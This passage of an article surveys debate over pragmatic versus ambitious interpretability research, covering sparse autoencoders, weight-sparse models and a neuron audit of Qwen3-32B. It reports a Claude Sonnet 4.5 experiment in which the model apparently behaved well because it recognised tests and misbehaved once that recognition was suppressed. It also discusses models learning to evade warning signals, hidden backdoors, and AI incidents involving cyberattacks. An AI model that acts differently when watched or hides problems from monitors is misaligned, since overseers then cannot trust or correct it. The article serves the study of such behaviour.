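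The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress largely by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. This taught the team little about whether the autoencoders were useful. Practical tests were more informative. For instance, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

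Their main example of success is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers got the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to understand the rest of the network.

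Nanda and colleagues call ambitious work one bet among several. They don't want it to stop, but they think it should be judged by what it achieves on practical tasks.

Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had focused on fully understanding networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that readable reasoning is declining. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in incidents that included cyberattacks on real people and systems, and someone has to find out why.

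Critics object to judging research this way. A commenter on the DeepMind team's essay argues that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, adds that work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources. The research that wins this comparison then survives, even if other research would have taught people more.

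### The case for ambitious interpretability

Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging with print statements, which show only a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the resulting picture can be wrong. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that a method is more likely to keep working, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails, if people know why it works.

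This matters most when a behaviour gives no outward sign. A pragmatic team can choose a good task only for a problem it already knows about, which rules out an unknown backdoor. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that developers who rely on a warning signal will tend to select models that no longer trigger it, including models that have only learned to hide the problem. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and would show what to repair.

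Gao also cites progress. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The weight-sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair to the earlier work, because these are new models built to be readable. Gao hopes researchers can next produce a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but accepts that fully understanding networks might be impossible.

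One reader replied that it probably is, at least for a person. Answering any question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it, which involves more detail than anyone can hold in mind. The reader saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only a more reliable answer. The objection would also apply to a commercial chip, except that a solver can rule out hidden structure in a block without anyone keeping the details in mind.

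Nick Cammarata of Goodfire makes the most optimistic recent case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image network appeared to store a car feature in a set of unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads the car feature back out of them. He thinks that many neurons that seem to have mixed meanings started with one meaning and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

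In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI used weaker tools on an older model and found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

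Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weight an analyst gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. If the percentages hold up, researchers would have something like the words and standard parts of a netlist without first training a dictionary, but they would still have to explain how millions of neurons work together.
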